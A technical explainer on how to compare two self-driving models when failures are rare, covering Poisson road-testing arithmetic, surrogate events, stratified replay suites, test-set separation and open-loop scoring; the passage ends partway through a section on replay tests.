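# Comparing two self-driving models when failures are rare: offline suites, simulated replay and regression tests

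## Why road hours cannot rank two good driving models in time

A driving model, also called a policy, is a neural network that turns camera images or other sensor input into a planned path, or directly into steering and speed commands. Companies that build self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems replace these networks often, and must decide each time whether the new network (the candidate) drives better than the current one (the incumbent). The obvious method is to drive both and count how often each one fails. This works within days for poor models, but good models fail so rarely that a small team runs out of time before it counts enough failures to tell the two apart.

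Suppose a team has two driving models. One fails on average once in 1,000 hours of driving and the other once in 10,000, but the team does not know which is which. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, under a stated definition of failure and stated road conditions. The arithmetic requires only that the team recognises a failure when it happens, such as a moment when the car would have left the road if the human had not taken over.

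The most useful publications on this kind of work come from comma.ai, a small firm whose driver-assistance system, openpilot, runs on many ordinary production cars under a driver's supervision. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's driving model in detail. The model takes images from a narrow and a wide camera and outputs a desired turning curvature and a desired acceleration, with no hand-written driving rules in between. In the version they put on the road, the network controlled only the steering, and a conventional cruise control handled speed. The company keeps its driving data as one-minute segments of video, vehicle signals and position. The largest training set in the paper held 400,000 segments, or about 6,700 hours.

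A team can test a model on a segment in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model receives the recorded images and the team scores its output, but the output doesn't affect the images that follow. If the model steers towards the ditch, the next image still shows the car in the middle of its lane, because that is where the car was during the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model's commands move a simulated car, and the next images depend on the car's new position, as they do in real driving.

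Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree badly, because small steering errors add up only in closed loop. Goff and colleagues trained one network only to imitate recorded human driving and two others in simulators. On 1,500 held-out segments, the imitation network had the smallest error in its predicted path, at 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. In a closed-loop simulator, however, it settled into a sensible lane position in 5 of 24 scenarios and completed 8 of 20 lane changes, while the other two each passed all 24 lane-position tests and at least 19 of the 20 lane changes. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) had already reported that standard open-loop metrics did not predict how well a model drove. Simulators can also misrepresent the road, so a team will naturally want to compare models on real roads and ask how many hours that would take.

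### Why the old model's hours do not carry over

The team might hope to save time by counting the incumbent's road hours towards the candidate's record. If the candidate is the incumbent plus a fix for one bad junction, they could argue that the thousands of hours already driven still count for everything except that junction.

All of a driving model's behaviours share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so training on one situation also changes weights that other situations depend on. In conventional software, by contrast, an engineer can edit the lane-change code without touching the braking code. When new training erases old skills on a large scale, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. *MindDrive* (2025), a study of a driving model that combines vision and language, reports a clear case. Two rounds of extra training in simulation gave the best result, a success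 rate of 55.09% on a closed-loop benchmark. Further rounds of the same training cut the rate to 45.12%, which the study attributes to forgetting.

Retraining on known failures, the case closest to the team's own, has the same trouble. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared ways of improving a planner on its hard cases. Retraining the whole planning network raised the general score only marginally and caused severe forgetting of cases it had handled before. Adding small adapter modules instead reduced the forgetting by 41% relative to full retraining with reinforcement learning, which still leaves more than half of it.

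*MindDrive*'s loss was visible in the average, but often the average rises even though the new model gets some cases wrong that the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating classifiers, gave these cases their standard name, negative flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new model can make fewer errors overall and still make them on different samples. Negative flips also occur in language models, where *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that reliably predicts which answers will flip.

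Suppose the incumbent has ten separate faults, each of which causes a failure once in 10,000 hours. Together they cause one failure per 1,000 hours. The candidate fixes all ten but introduces one new fault, equally rare, at a kind of roundabout that the incumbent always handled. The candidate fails a tenth as often overall, but it is worse for a driver who lives next to such a roundabout. The incumbent's clean record at roundabouts would not have revealed the new fault, so the candidate needs road hours of its own.

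### Failures as a Poisson process

The usual mathematical model for rare failures is the Poisson process. Cut the driving into very short slices and suppose that in every slice the car has the same tiny chance of failing, whatever happened in the slices before. Write λ for the failure rate and T for the hours driven, so that λT is the expected number of failures. The probability of exactly k failures is then

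P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

and the probability of none at all is e^(−λT). A team that counts per trip or per scenario would use a series of yes-or-no trials (a Bernoulli process) instead. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, treat this as a choice of metric that comes before any inference. For failures as rare as these the two models give almost the same numbers.

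A model that has driven T hours without a failure still has a failure rate above zero, but the clean run gives an upper bound on that rate. A model with rate λ completes such a run with probability e^(−λT), which equals 5% when λT = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, or about 3. Any model with a rate above 3/T would therefore complete T hours without a failure less than 5% of the time, and statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper bound on the rate. The 95% is how often the procedure would give a correct bound if people repeated it many times, not the probability that this particular model's true rate is below 3/T.

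The same formula appears in ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard sets the distance to drive at −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate and permits no hazardous event over that distance. Here α is the tolerated chance of passing a system that is not good enough.

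### The hours for the two models

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once per 1,000 hours, the team needs about 3,000 failure-free hours. A car driven for a full-time working year covers about 2,000 hours, so this is about 1.5 car-years.

The trouble is what the test does to the good model. A model that truly fails once in 10,000 hours expects 0.3 failures in that time, and gets through cleanly with probability e^(−0.3), or 74%. About one time in four the team would reject the model it was looking for. It can buy protection against this by driving longer and tolerating a failure or two:

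| Failures allowed | Hours needed | Car-years | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 model passes | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,996 | 1.5 | 5% | 74% |
| at most one | 4,744 | 2.4 | 5% | 92% |
| at most two | 6,296 | 3.1 | 5% | 97% |

The team has to choose its row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 3,000 clean hours, has a failure at hour 2,000, and then extends the test to 4,744 hours, using the row that allows one failure. Under that policy, a model that averages one failure per 1,000 hours passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The increase is modest for one extension but grows with more. For this reason, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* rules out extending a failed test. It requires the team to modify the system if the event was serious enough, and to begin a new test.

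All of this assumes that the team has a fixed benchmark to beat. The team in the example does, because it knows both failure rates but not which model has which, so it could test one model and infer the other's rate. Real teams know neither rate, so they have to drive both models and compare two uncertain counts.

The exact test for that situation can be done by hand. If both models drive the same number of hours and are equally good, each failure is equally likely to come from either one. The probability that a given model has all of the first five failures is then 1/32, about 3%, which is significant at the one-sided 5% level. For four failures the probability is 1/16, which is not significant. If the better model has one failure, the worse one needs at least seven. The team therefore cannot find a significant difference until it has seen at least five failures, and a model that fails once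 in 1,000 hours takes 5,000 hours on average to produce that many.

Each model must drive about 9,250 hours to give an 80% chance of a score lopsided enough to rank them. Summing over all possible scores gives a power of 79% at 9,000 hours per model and 84% at 10,000. The typical score at 9,250 hours is nine failures to one. Those hours amount to 4.6 car-years per model, or a little over nine for the pair. A team with five test cars, each with a full-time driver, would need 22 months.

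Most updates probably bring less than a tenfold improvement, which makes the difference harder to detect. If the candidate were only twice as good as the incumbent (one failure in 2,000 hours against one in 1,000), each model would need about 36,000 hours by a normal approximation, or 36 car-years for both. Customer fleets can gather hours at this scale quickly, but only by putting the untested model in customers' cars. Running both models on the same recorded segments reduces the driving required, because it removes chance differences in the situations each model encounters.

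### The RAND study and the 2017 lemma

The best-known version of this calculation compares autonomous cars with human drivers rather than two driving models. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. They assumed a constant chance of failure per mile and a test fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night all year at an average of 25 miles per hour.

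This fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 12.5 years, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Showing with 80% power that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

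How long a road test takes depends mainly on how rare the event is, which is the main reason a team's definition of failure matters so much. According to the report, nobody can prove a self-driving car safe by driving it when the measure is deaths, and people usually take this as its overall conclusion. But more common events require far fewer miles. At 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the failure-free test takes 1.6 million miles, which the report's fleet would drive in a month.

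Kalra and Paddock's mileage estimates are also deliberately low, because they treat the human death rate as a known constant. They note that this rate is itself an estimate, and that a test treating both rates as uncertain would need even more miles. Both rates are uncertain when a team compares two of its own driving models. However, the team in the example needs car-years rather than centuries because it is looking for a tenfold difference, while Kalra and Paddock were looking for a 20% difference.

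One trap awaits anyone who reuses the report's formula. For a benchmark rate λ₀ and a lower true rate λ₁, the hours or miles required are

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

If λ₀ is one failure in 1,000 hours and λ₁ is one in 10,000, the formula gives n = 764 hours. That is too few, because a model that fails once in 1,000 hours has a 47% chance of driving 764 hours without a failure. The formula uses a normal approximation, which Kalra and Paddock recommend when more than 30 failures are expected. The expected number for the better model is 0.08, so only the exact Poisson sums are safe here.

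*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) states the difficulty as a lemma. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and were arguing for a formal model of safe driving in place of statistics, so they had a reason to present the statistics as hopeless, but the mathematics is sound. If an accident has probability p per sample, with p below 0.1, the probability of seeing no accident in 1/p independent samples is (1 − p)^(1/p). Since 1 − x is at least e^(−2x) for small x, this probability is at least e^(−2), about 13.5%. Hence no fixed validation procedure that receives only 1/p samples can reliably distinguish a system with accident probability p from one that never has accidents.

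The bound is loose. For small p, the true probability is close to e^(−1), or 37%, so the worse model has a 37% chance of driving 1,000 hours without a failure. If both models drive 1,000 hours, neither fails in one case out of three, and the team finishes a full car-year of testing with identical, failure-free records for the two models.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human death rate at one per million hours and assumed a speed of 30 miles per hour, so they calculated that it would take 30 million miles to show that a machine matches that rate. They thought society would demand a machine a thousand times safer, which raises the figure to 30 billion. RAND's figure for matching human drivers is 275 million miles, about nine times theirs, for two reasons. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count 1/p samples, where p is the probability of a death in an hour, but 95% confidence takes three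 times as many. Their round figure for the death rate is also about three times RAND's when both are in the same units.

All holders of autonomous-vehicle permits in California together logged more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California*. That count excludes miles driven under deployment permits. At that pace, test driving would take about 30 years to reach RAND's 275 million miles, even counting all companies' cars as if they ran the same software.

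### Why the Poisson figures are too low

Every number so far assumes that failures occur at a constant rate and independently of one another. Zhao and colleagues point out that neither assumption may hold when the software or the surroundings change, though they still consider the Poisson model a useful approximation. Most departures from these assumptions make the team's task harder.

Road hours are a sample of driving, and their value as evidence depends on how the team chooses its routes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that anyone can pile up miles on empty roads. Even an honest team tends to drive near its office, and by the hundredth pass along the same loop it learns little about roads elsewhere. Its 3,000 hours may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent hours.

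Weather causes a similar problem. A model might fail once in 100 hours in snow and never otherwise. If a tenth of all driving in its region happens in snow, its failure rate over the year is one in 1,000 hours. If the team tests it for 3,000 snow-free hours between April and October, it is certain to pass, but the Poisson formula, using the yearly rate, gives it only a 5% chance of passing.

When conditions vary between test campaigns, a campaign is more likely to have no failures than the Poisson model predicts for the same average rate. Suppose a bad model has three expected failures per 3,000-hour campaign on average, but one in a mild year and five in a harsh one, with both kinds of year equally common. Its chance of finishing a campaign without a failure is the average of e^(−1) and e^(−5), or about 19%. A team that assumes a constant rate of three would calculate e^(−3), or about 5%,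 and so underestimate how often a bad model passes.

The software also changes during the test, because engineers keep working on the parts of the system outside the driving model. comma.ai's *openpilot 0.11* describes a release with both a new driving model and a different method of steering control for some Toyotas. Hours on those cars before and after the steering change would belong to different systems even if the driving model had stayed the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strict view that the count of hours should start again after a change to even a single line of the planning code, since nobody can know that the change did not introduce a new failure.

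A driving model may also be replaced before a road test of it ends. In 2025 comma.ai released *openpilot 0.10*, with an entirely new way of training its driving models and the stated aim of preserving the previous generation's reliability. A long road test would check that claim. But *openpilot 0.10.3* then changed the artificial disturbances used in training, and by 19 January 2026 the company had merged the next generation, trained entirely in a learned simulator, into openpilot's nightly development version. A team with five cars that had begun a 22-month comparison the day 0.10 came out would have been at most a little over halfway through. Finishing the test would show which of two superseded models was better. The recorded segments would stay useful for longer, because the team could run any later model on them within an afternoon.

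## Defining a failure and choosing the test segments

Before a team runs two models over the same recordings, it has to write down what counts as a failure and choose the recordings. Both choices affect the comparison. A model that leaves its lane once in 1,000 hours may hit something only once in 100,000 hours, and either model can look good on segments that happen to suit it.

### Failures that a program can detect

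A suite can hold thousands of segments, and the team will rerun it for every candidate, so a program has to judge the results. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020), the tester lists in advance the states that count as failures, and the simulation stops when it reaches one of them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each case of its basic competency test as one for a crash and zero for anything else.

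A team working on a driver-assistance system needs a longer list. The thresholds here are only examples:

| Failure | Rule for the program | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The car's outline overlaps another road user or a fixed object | Needs the position and size of everything nearby |
| Leaving the lane | A wheel is over the line by 20 cm for half a second, with no lane change under way | Worn lines, or old lines in a work zone |
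| Running a signal | The front bumper crosses the stop line on red | Matching each light to its lane |
| Needed intervention | The human took over, and the model would have reached another failure in this table within five seconds | Needs a simulator to show what would have happened |
| Harsh braking | Deceleration exceeds 4 m/s² with nothing ahead to justify it | Deciding what justifies it |

The team should set its thresholds before seeing any results, because otherwise it can nearly always find one that favours the model it hopes to release.

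Interventions need the most care because drivers also take over to leave the motorway, to let someone merge, or out of impatience. A raw count mixes these with takeovers where the driver had to correct the model.

The collision rule also counts crashes that aren't the self-driving car's fault, such as when another driver hits it from behind at a red light. To check whether a failure was avoidable, Nishiyama and colleagues rewind the simulation by one reaction time and hand control to either the same planner with other settings or a separate policy trained to avoid collisions. If the replacement avoids the collision, the failure was avoidable. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, instead use a simulated skilled human driver, following a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. This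 driver reacts after 0.92 seconds on average and brakes at up to 6 m/s². Because the reaction time varies between runs, they repeat each scene at least seven times, until it is clear whether the driver crashes more than half the time.

A short rewind misses mistakes the model made earlier. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car that stays in another vehicle's blind spot, making a sudden cut-in more likely. One second before impact, no driver could have avoided the crash, but a better model wouldn't have been in the blind spot. Recording unavoidable collisions separately is therefore safer than deleting them.

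Some faults make a model unfit for release even though they never come close to causing a crash. For *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai started simulated drives on an empty highway at several speeds and let the model settle at a speed, because earlier models had not reliably settled at reasonable ones. An automated check can fail any run that settles outside a set range. comma.ai also publishes reports on each model. One shown in *openpilot 0.9.9* compares the model's output with the human driver's path in a scene full of traffic cones.

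### Mild events as a proxy for severe ones

Harsh braking is far more common than crashing and so easier to count, but more harsh braking doesn't necessarily mean more crashes. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes the usual three levels of severity. Interactions are ordinary encounters between road users, conflicts are interactions that approach a collision, and near misses are conflicts severe enough to deserve a safety review.

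Researchers often rank the severity of an event by its time-to-collision, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their current speed and direction. A car 20 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of two seconds. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) gives one second as an example of a danger threshold. But drivers brake and steer, and *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that many events below 1.5 seconds end safely. It describes such measures as reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

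The best-known data come from the American 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary drivers with cameras and sensors in their cars. Guo (2010), in *Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, counts 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder incidents. Only five of the crashes caused injuries, so there were more than 1,600 milder incidents for every injury crash. If milder incidents were a reliable proxy for injury crashes, a team could compare two models in days.

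Guo sets two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes. Both must have the same or similar causes, and their frequencies must rise and fall together across settings. The 100-Car data largely meet the frequency condition. Near-crashes and crashes had almost the same distribution over weather, lighting and road surface, and drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes.

The causes match much less well. Knipling notes in *Naturalistic Driving Events* that the events that triggered the crashes and those that triggered the near-crashes correlated at only 0.18. Drivers reacted before 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. When the conflict was with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. This difference comes partly from the definitions, since a timely reaction often turns a would-be crash into a near-crash. Guo's team argued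 that the driver's last response is not part of the cause. Knipling replied that absent or faulty reactions made up 65% of the known driver errors in a large study of truck crashes.

Knipling's position is stronger for driving models. Suppose that at night the incumbent detects stationary vehicles late and brakes hard, while the candidate doesn't detect them at all. The candidate would then have fewer harsh-braking events but more crashes.

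A mild event works as a proxy for a severe one only if whatever reduces the mild event also reduces the severe one. The 100-Car numbers show how this can fail even in a less extreme case. Single-vehicle events, such as hitting an obstacle or a parked car, made up 37 of the 69 crashes but only 59 of the 761 near-crashes. A candidate model might have 50% more single-vehicle events but half as many of every other kind. If the ratio of crashes to near-crashes within each kind stayed the same, near-crashes would fall by 42%, from 761 to about 440, but crashes would rise from 69 to about 72.

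Data from cars already on the road are more encouraging, because milder and more serious outcomes fell together, though not always by the same proportion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison in which Waymo's driverless cars, over 7.1 million miles, had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, property-damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower. However, the milder events in these figures are already crashes, so they are much closer to the serious outcomes than harsh braking is to a crash.

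Hard braking has some support as an indicator of crash risk. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared braking data from Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes in Virginia and California. In both states, roads with more hard braking had more crashes, after adjustment for road type and other features. But the coefficient linking braking to crashes was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, so a conversion factor from one state would not work in the other. The study also identifies dangerous roads, which is a different task from identifying the more dangerous of two drivers on the same road.

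Knipling accepts narrow pairings, such as hard braking with forward collisions in traffic, and a team can use these for its road data. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* is more favourable to near-crashes, but recommends them specifically for modelling events of moderate and high severity. In a simulator, the team can count collisions and lane departures directly because nobody gets hurt.

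### Failure rate as exposure times chance

Severe failures are still rare in a simulator if the team replays ordinary driving. The way round this is to split the failure rate by kind of situation:

λ = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + eₙpₙ

Here eᵢ is the exposure rate, the number of times situation i occurs per hour of driving, and pᵢ is the chance that the model fails in one such encounter. The team can measure the two separately. It can estimate exposure rates from recorded driving, whether a person or a model was driving, and the chances of failure from tests on segments that contain the situation. The team can collect far more of these segments than a random hour of driving would contain.

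Suppose the two example models can fail in only three situations:

| Situation | Encounters per hour | Chance of failing, worse model | Failures per hour | Chance of failing, better model | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Work zone | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.00025 | 0.00005 |
| Emergency vehicle | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0015 | 0.00003 |
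| Total | | | 0.001 | | 0.0001 |

Overall, one model fails once in 1,000 hours and the other once in 10,000. The worse model is 50 times as likely to fail around an emergency vehicle as around a cut-in, but cut-ins cause twice as many of its failures because they are 100 times as common.

Versions of this sum are common in the field. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) combines exposure estimates with a tolerable rate for each level of severity. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also multiplies each term by the severity of the crash, which gives a risk of harm instead of a failure rate.

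The situations must not overlap, or the sum counts some failures twice. A cut-in inside a work zone, for example, needs a rule that assigns it to one category. The situations must also cover all driving, which real lists never do, so failures that fit no category have to be handled separately. The exposure rates also depend partly on the model, because one that leaves a long gap ahead will meet more cut-ins than the human drivers in the recordings did.

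### How many encounters the team needs

The 3/T bound for failure-free hours works for encounters too: about 3/p clean encounters rule out a failure chance of p. For the worse model's chances, this gives:

| Situation | Failure-free encounters needed | Road hours to meet that many | Chance that the better model gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 15,000 | 7,500 | 86% |
| Work zone | 1,500 | 7,500 | 69% |
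| Emergency vehicle | 300 | 15,000 | 64% |

Together these make 16,800 encounters. If each fits in a one-minute segment, the suite lasts 280 hours. The worse model should fail nine times on it and the better one about once. Getting the same result on the road took more than 9,000 hours per model. In 280 hours of randomly chosen driving, the worse model would fail only 0.28 times on average. These estimates assume that a model fails as often in replay as on the road.

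At 0.02 emergency vehicles an hour, a team needs 15,000 hours of recordings to find 300. comma.ai's largest published training set, at about 6,700 hours, would contain only about 130 if the same rate applied. But the team needs to collect these segments only once and can reuse them for every later model.

Measuring a small chance of failure takes much longer than ruling out a large one. The relative error of an estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so ten failures give an error of about 32%. To see ten failures from the better model at cut-ins, the team would need a million cut-ins, or half a million hours of driving, so it will have to settle for an upper bound on that model's failure rate there.

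### Errors in the exposure rates

de Gelder and Op den Camp show how to measure exposure. Their software tags each nearby vehicle with labels such as "changing lane" or "leading vehicle" and then searches for combinations. A cut-in is a vehicle that is changing lane and becomes the leading vehicle while it does so. In 63 hours of driving they found 297 cut-ins, or 4.71 an hour, and 1,300 cases of a leading vehicle slowing down, or 20.6 an hour.

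With 297 events, chance alone leaves an error of about 6% in the cut-in rate. The true uncertainty is larger, because all the data came from 20 drivers on one 50-kilometre route, and another route could have different traffic. Sixty-three hours is far too short for measuring rare situations. If emergency vehicles appear at a rate of 0.02 an hour, the team would expect to see 1.3 of them in that time, and would have a 28% chance of seeing none. It would need about 5,000 hours to record 100 encounters, which would reduce the error to 10%.

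An error in a situation's exposure rate affects the total failure rate in proportion to that situation's share of the failures. If emergency vehicles are twice as common as the team thinks, the worse model's failure rate is 20% higher than estimated and the better model's is 30% higher. No set of exposure rates could reverse the ranking, because the better model is less likely to fail in every row of the example.

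When each model does better in some situations, the ranking can change with the exposure rates. Take a candidate that halves the worse model's chance of failing at cut-ins, to 0.0001, but doubles its chance at emergency vehicles, to 0.02. At the stated exposure rates, the two models tie at one failure in 1,000 hours. If emergency vehicles are half as common, the candidate wins, with 0.0008 failures per hour against 0.0009. If they are twice as common, it loses, with 0.0014 against 0.0012. In such a case, the team should work on measuring the exposure rate better before it runs more tests. Zhao and colleagues add that exposure drifts as new roads open and roadworks start and end, so old rates need checking.

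### The 2025 case for a statistical foundation

Zhao and colleagues complain more broadly that companies test on chosen scenarios without being able to say when they have tested enough or how much risk remains. A suite may cover every category on a list and still give no failure rate, because coverage doesn't measure how often each category occurs in real driving. Finding more faults doesn't guarantee a safer car either. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of those could prevent fewer failures than fixing one fault that causes them often.

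They take their remedy from software testing. Driving ordinary miles is like testing a program on randomly chosen inputs, and scenario testing is like dividing the inputs into classes and testing each class. They define the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario and write it as the same kind of weighted sum as above.

They then ask which method leaves the car safer after the team fixes the faults it finds. In their simplest model, the car has one fault that causes a failure with probability q per random scenario, and the team removes it completely if a test exposes it. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is q(1 − q)^t. With scenario testing, it is q times the probability that every test in every class misses the fault. If the fault lies within one class and the team divides its tests equally among n classes, scenario testing is better when that class makes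 up much less than 1/n of real driving, and worse when it makes up much more.

Suppose the team has 3,000 tests for the three situations in the example, and the only fault makes the model fail at 1% of emergency vehicles. If the team picks encounters at random, about 27 will involve emergency vehicles, and the tests will miss the fault 76% of the time. If it splits the tests equally, 1,000 will involve emergency vehicles, and the tests will almost certainly find the fault. If the only fault instead affects one cut-in in 5,000, random selection misses it 58% of the time and an equal split misses it 82% of the time. This is a good reason to keep random driving in the suite alongside the rare situations.

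The paper's worked example is invented and concerns a simulator. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The calculation gives 83%, so the simulator fails. Another 2,000 runs raise the confidence to only 91%. An improved simulator with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs just passes, and 50,000 further runs put its near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%.

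That last interval is narrow, but it applies only to the simulator. The failure rate on the road is still estimated from 500 scenarios and could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method also helps little with rare failures. A model that fails in one of every 5,000 cut-ins would probably have no failures in 500 road encounters, and a tolerance of two percentage points is 100 times the failure rate the team wants to measure.

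### Assembling the suite

A sensible suite starts with a random sample of ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This doesn't mean ordinary driving is riskier, since most driving is ordinary, but a suite containing only unusual situations, such as fire engines and roadworks, would miss most of those crashes. The random sample also provides a check on the exposure rates. However, it isn't enough to certify everything outside the listed situations, because even 500 hours without a failure only lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 167 hours.

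The team then adds strata, which are groups of segments that each contain one rare situation. This oversamples rare situations, so the team has to correct for it when calculating a failure rate. If the model fails on kᵢ of the nᵢ segments in a stratum, that stratum contributes eᵢ × kᵢ/nᵢ failures per hour, where eᵢ is the number of times the situation occurs per hour of driving. In the suite of 16,800, each failure at a cut-in or a work zone adds 0.00013 per hour, and each failure at an emergency vehicle adds half that. The team also adds failures from the random sample, divided by the hours in that sample, but counts only those that belong to no stratum. The plain percentage of segments passed doesn't measure how often the model would fail on the road, because it changes whenever someone adds more segments of one kind.

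For a fixed number of segments, the estimate of the total rate is most precise when each stratum's size is proportional to eᵢ√pᵢ, a rule called Neyman allocation. With the worse model's chances of failure, this rule would give cut-ins 72% of the segments, work zones 23% and emergency vehicles 5%. The suite above gives them 89%, 9% and 2%. Switching to the better split would reduce the error in the worse model's total rate only from 35% to 30%, so rough sizes are good enough.

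The weights work only if the segments in a stratum resemble what the car will encounter. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* requires the same of its scenario database. A team that keeps only the most dramatic cut-ins will overestimate the failure rate, and choosing segments from one model's failures biases the comparison against that model. Random selection, however, yields mostly easy segments. For example, de Gelder and Op den Camp estimate that a leading vehicle brakes at an average of more than 2.34 m/s² about once in ten hours, or in roughly one of every 200 braking events. The team can put hard braking in a separate stratum with its own exposure rate.

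Finding rare segments takes human time. Emergency vehicles appear 0.02 times an hour, or in about one segment in 3,000. Suppose a detector searches 15,000 hours, finds all 300 segments with emergency vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A person must then check about 9,300 segments, which takes 78 hours at 30 seconds each. That is manageable, but a real detector would also miss some of the 300. If it misses a fifth of them, the measured exposure rate is a fifth too low. The driving model may also fail more often around the vehicles the detector missed, which would make the measured chance of failing too low as well.

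Duplicate scenes make a suite look larger than it is. A test car that drives past the same roadworks every day for a month records them dozens of times. Statisticians estimate the effective number of segments as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of segments, m is the number per site and ρ is the correlation between results at the same site. With 1,500 work-zone segments from 100 sites and a correlation of 0.5, the team has the equivalent of about 190 independent segments. It should limit the number of segments from any one site and look for more sites.

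### Keeping the test segments separate

A model can do well on a segment because it saw something very similar in training. If the team picks one-minute test segments at random, the training data may include the minutes just before and after a test segment, with the same road, the same weather and the same lorry ahead. The team therefore has to assign each whole drive to either the training set or the test set.

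Separating by drive still leaves the same junction in both sets on different days, so the team should also keep some routes out of training. Separating by date protects against shared weather and temporary roadworks. If the test drives are also more recent than the training drives, the test is closer to real use, where the model always drives on roads as they are after its training ended. A learned simulator needs the same separation, since it may also have memorised the segments.

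Even a clean test set becomes less reliable as engineers reuse it. Suppose a team trains 20 candidates that are all as bad as the worse model, each expected to fail nine times on the suite. If their results are independent, the best of the 20 will typically fail about four times, and the team will believe it has halved the failure rate. The team should therefore lock away part of every stratum, perhaps a third, and let nobody tune on it. Only the final candidate and the incumbent are run on the locked segments, and engineers receive the totals without the videos. Once someone has studied a locked failure to fix it, the team should move that segment to the development set and replace it with a new one.

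## Scoring a model on recorded drives without letting it steer

Of the tests a team can run with its suite, an open-loop test takes the fewest resources. The team plays every recording to both models and scores what they plan.

For each segment, a program passes the video frames to the model in order, along with any other input the model receives in the car, such as the current speed. A model with memory needs a few seconds of frames before its output is worth scoring. At each later frame, the program saves the planned path, a list of positions for the car to reach over, say, the next four seconds. The recording shows where the car was at those times, so the program can compare the two paths. It has to skip frames in the last four seconds of the segment because the recording ends before there is a full four-second human path to compare.

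Researchers usually reduce the comparison to two numbers. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the planned and driven positions, and the final displacement error is the distance at the last position. If the plan is off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2 metres after one, two, three and four seconds, the average error is 0.5 metres and the final error is 1.2 metres. Researchers then average each error over all frames and segments.

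At 20 frames a second, the suite of 16,800 one-minute segments holds about 20 million frames. A graphics processor that handles 1,000 frames a second would need 5.6 hours per model, and eight would need 42 minutes. A closed-loop test is slower because it has to produce a new image after every command. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put the difference at orders of magnitude in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*

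### Detecting changes, measuring error and checking one behaviour

The strictest use of a recording is to check that the software's output has not changed. openpilot runs as a set of separate programs, called processes. comma.ai's documentation page *Process replay* describes a test that feeds a recorded segment through each process and compares the output with a stored result known to be good. The test includes one segment for each make of car and covers nine processes, including those for control, radar, planning and location. If the output differs, the developer has to check whether the change was intentional and, if it was, update the stored result. Developers can run the test on a local machine.

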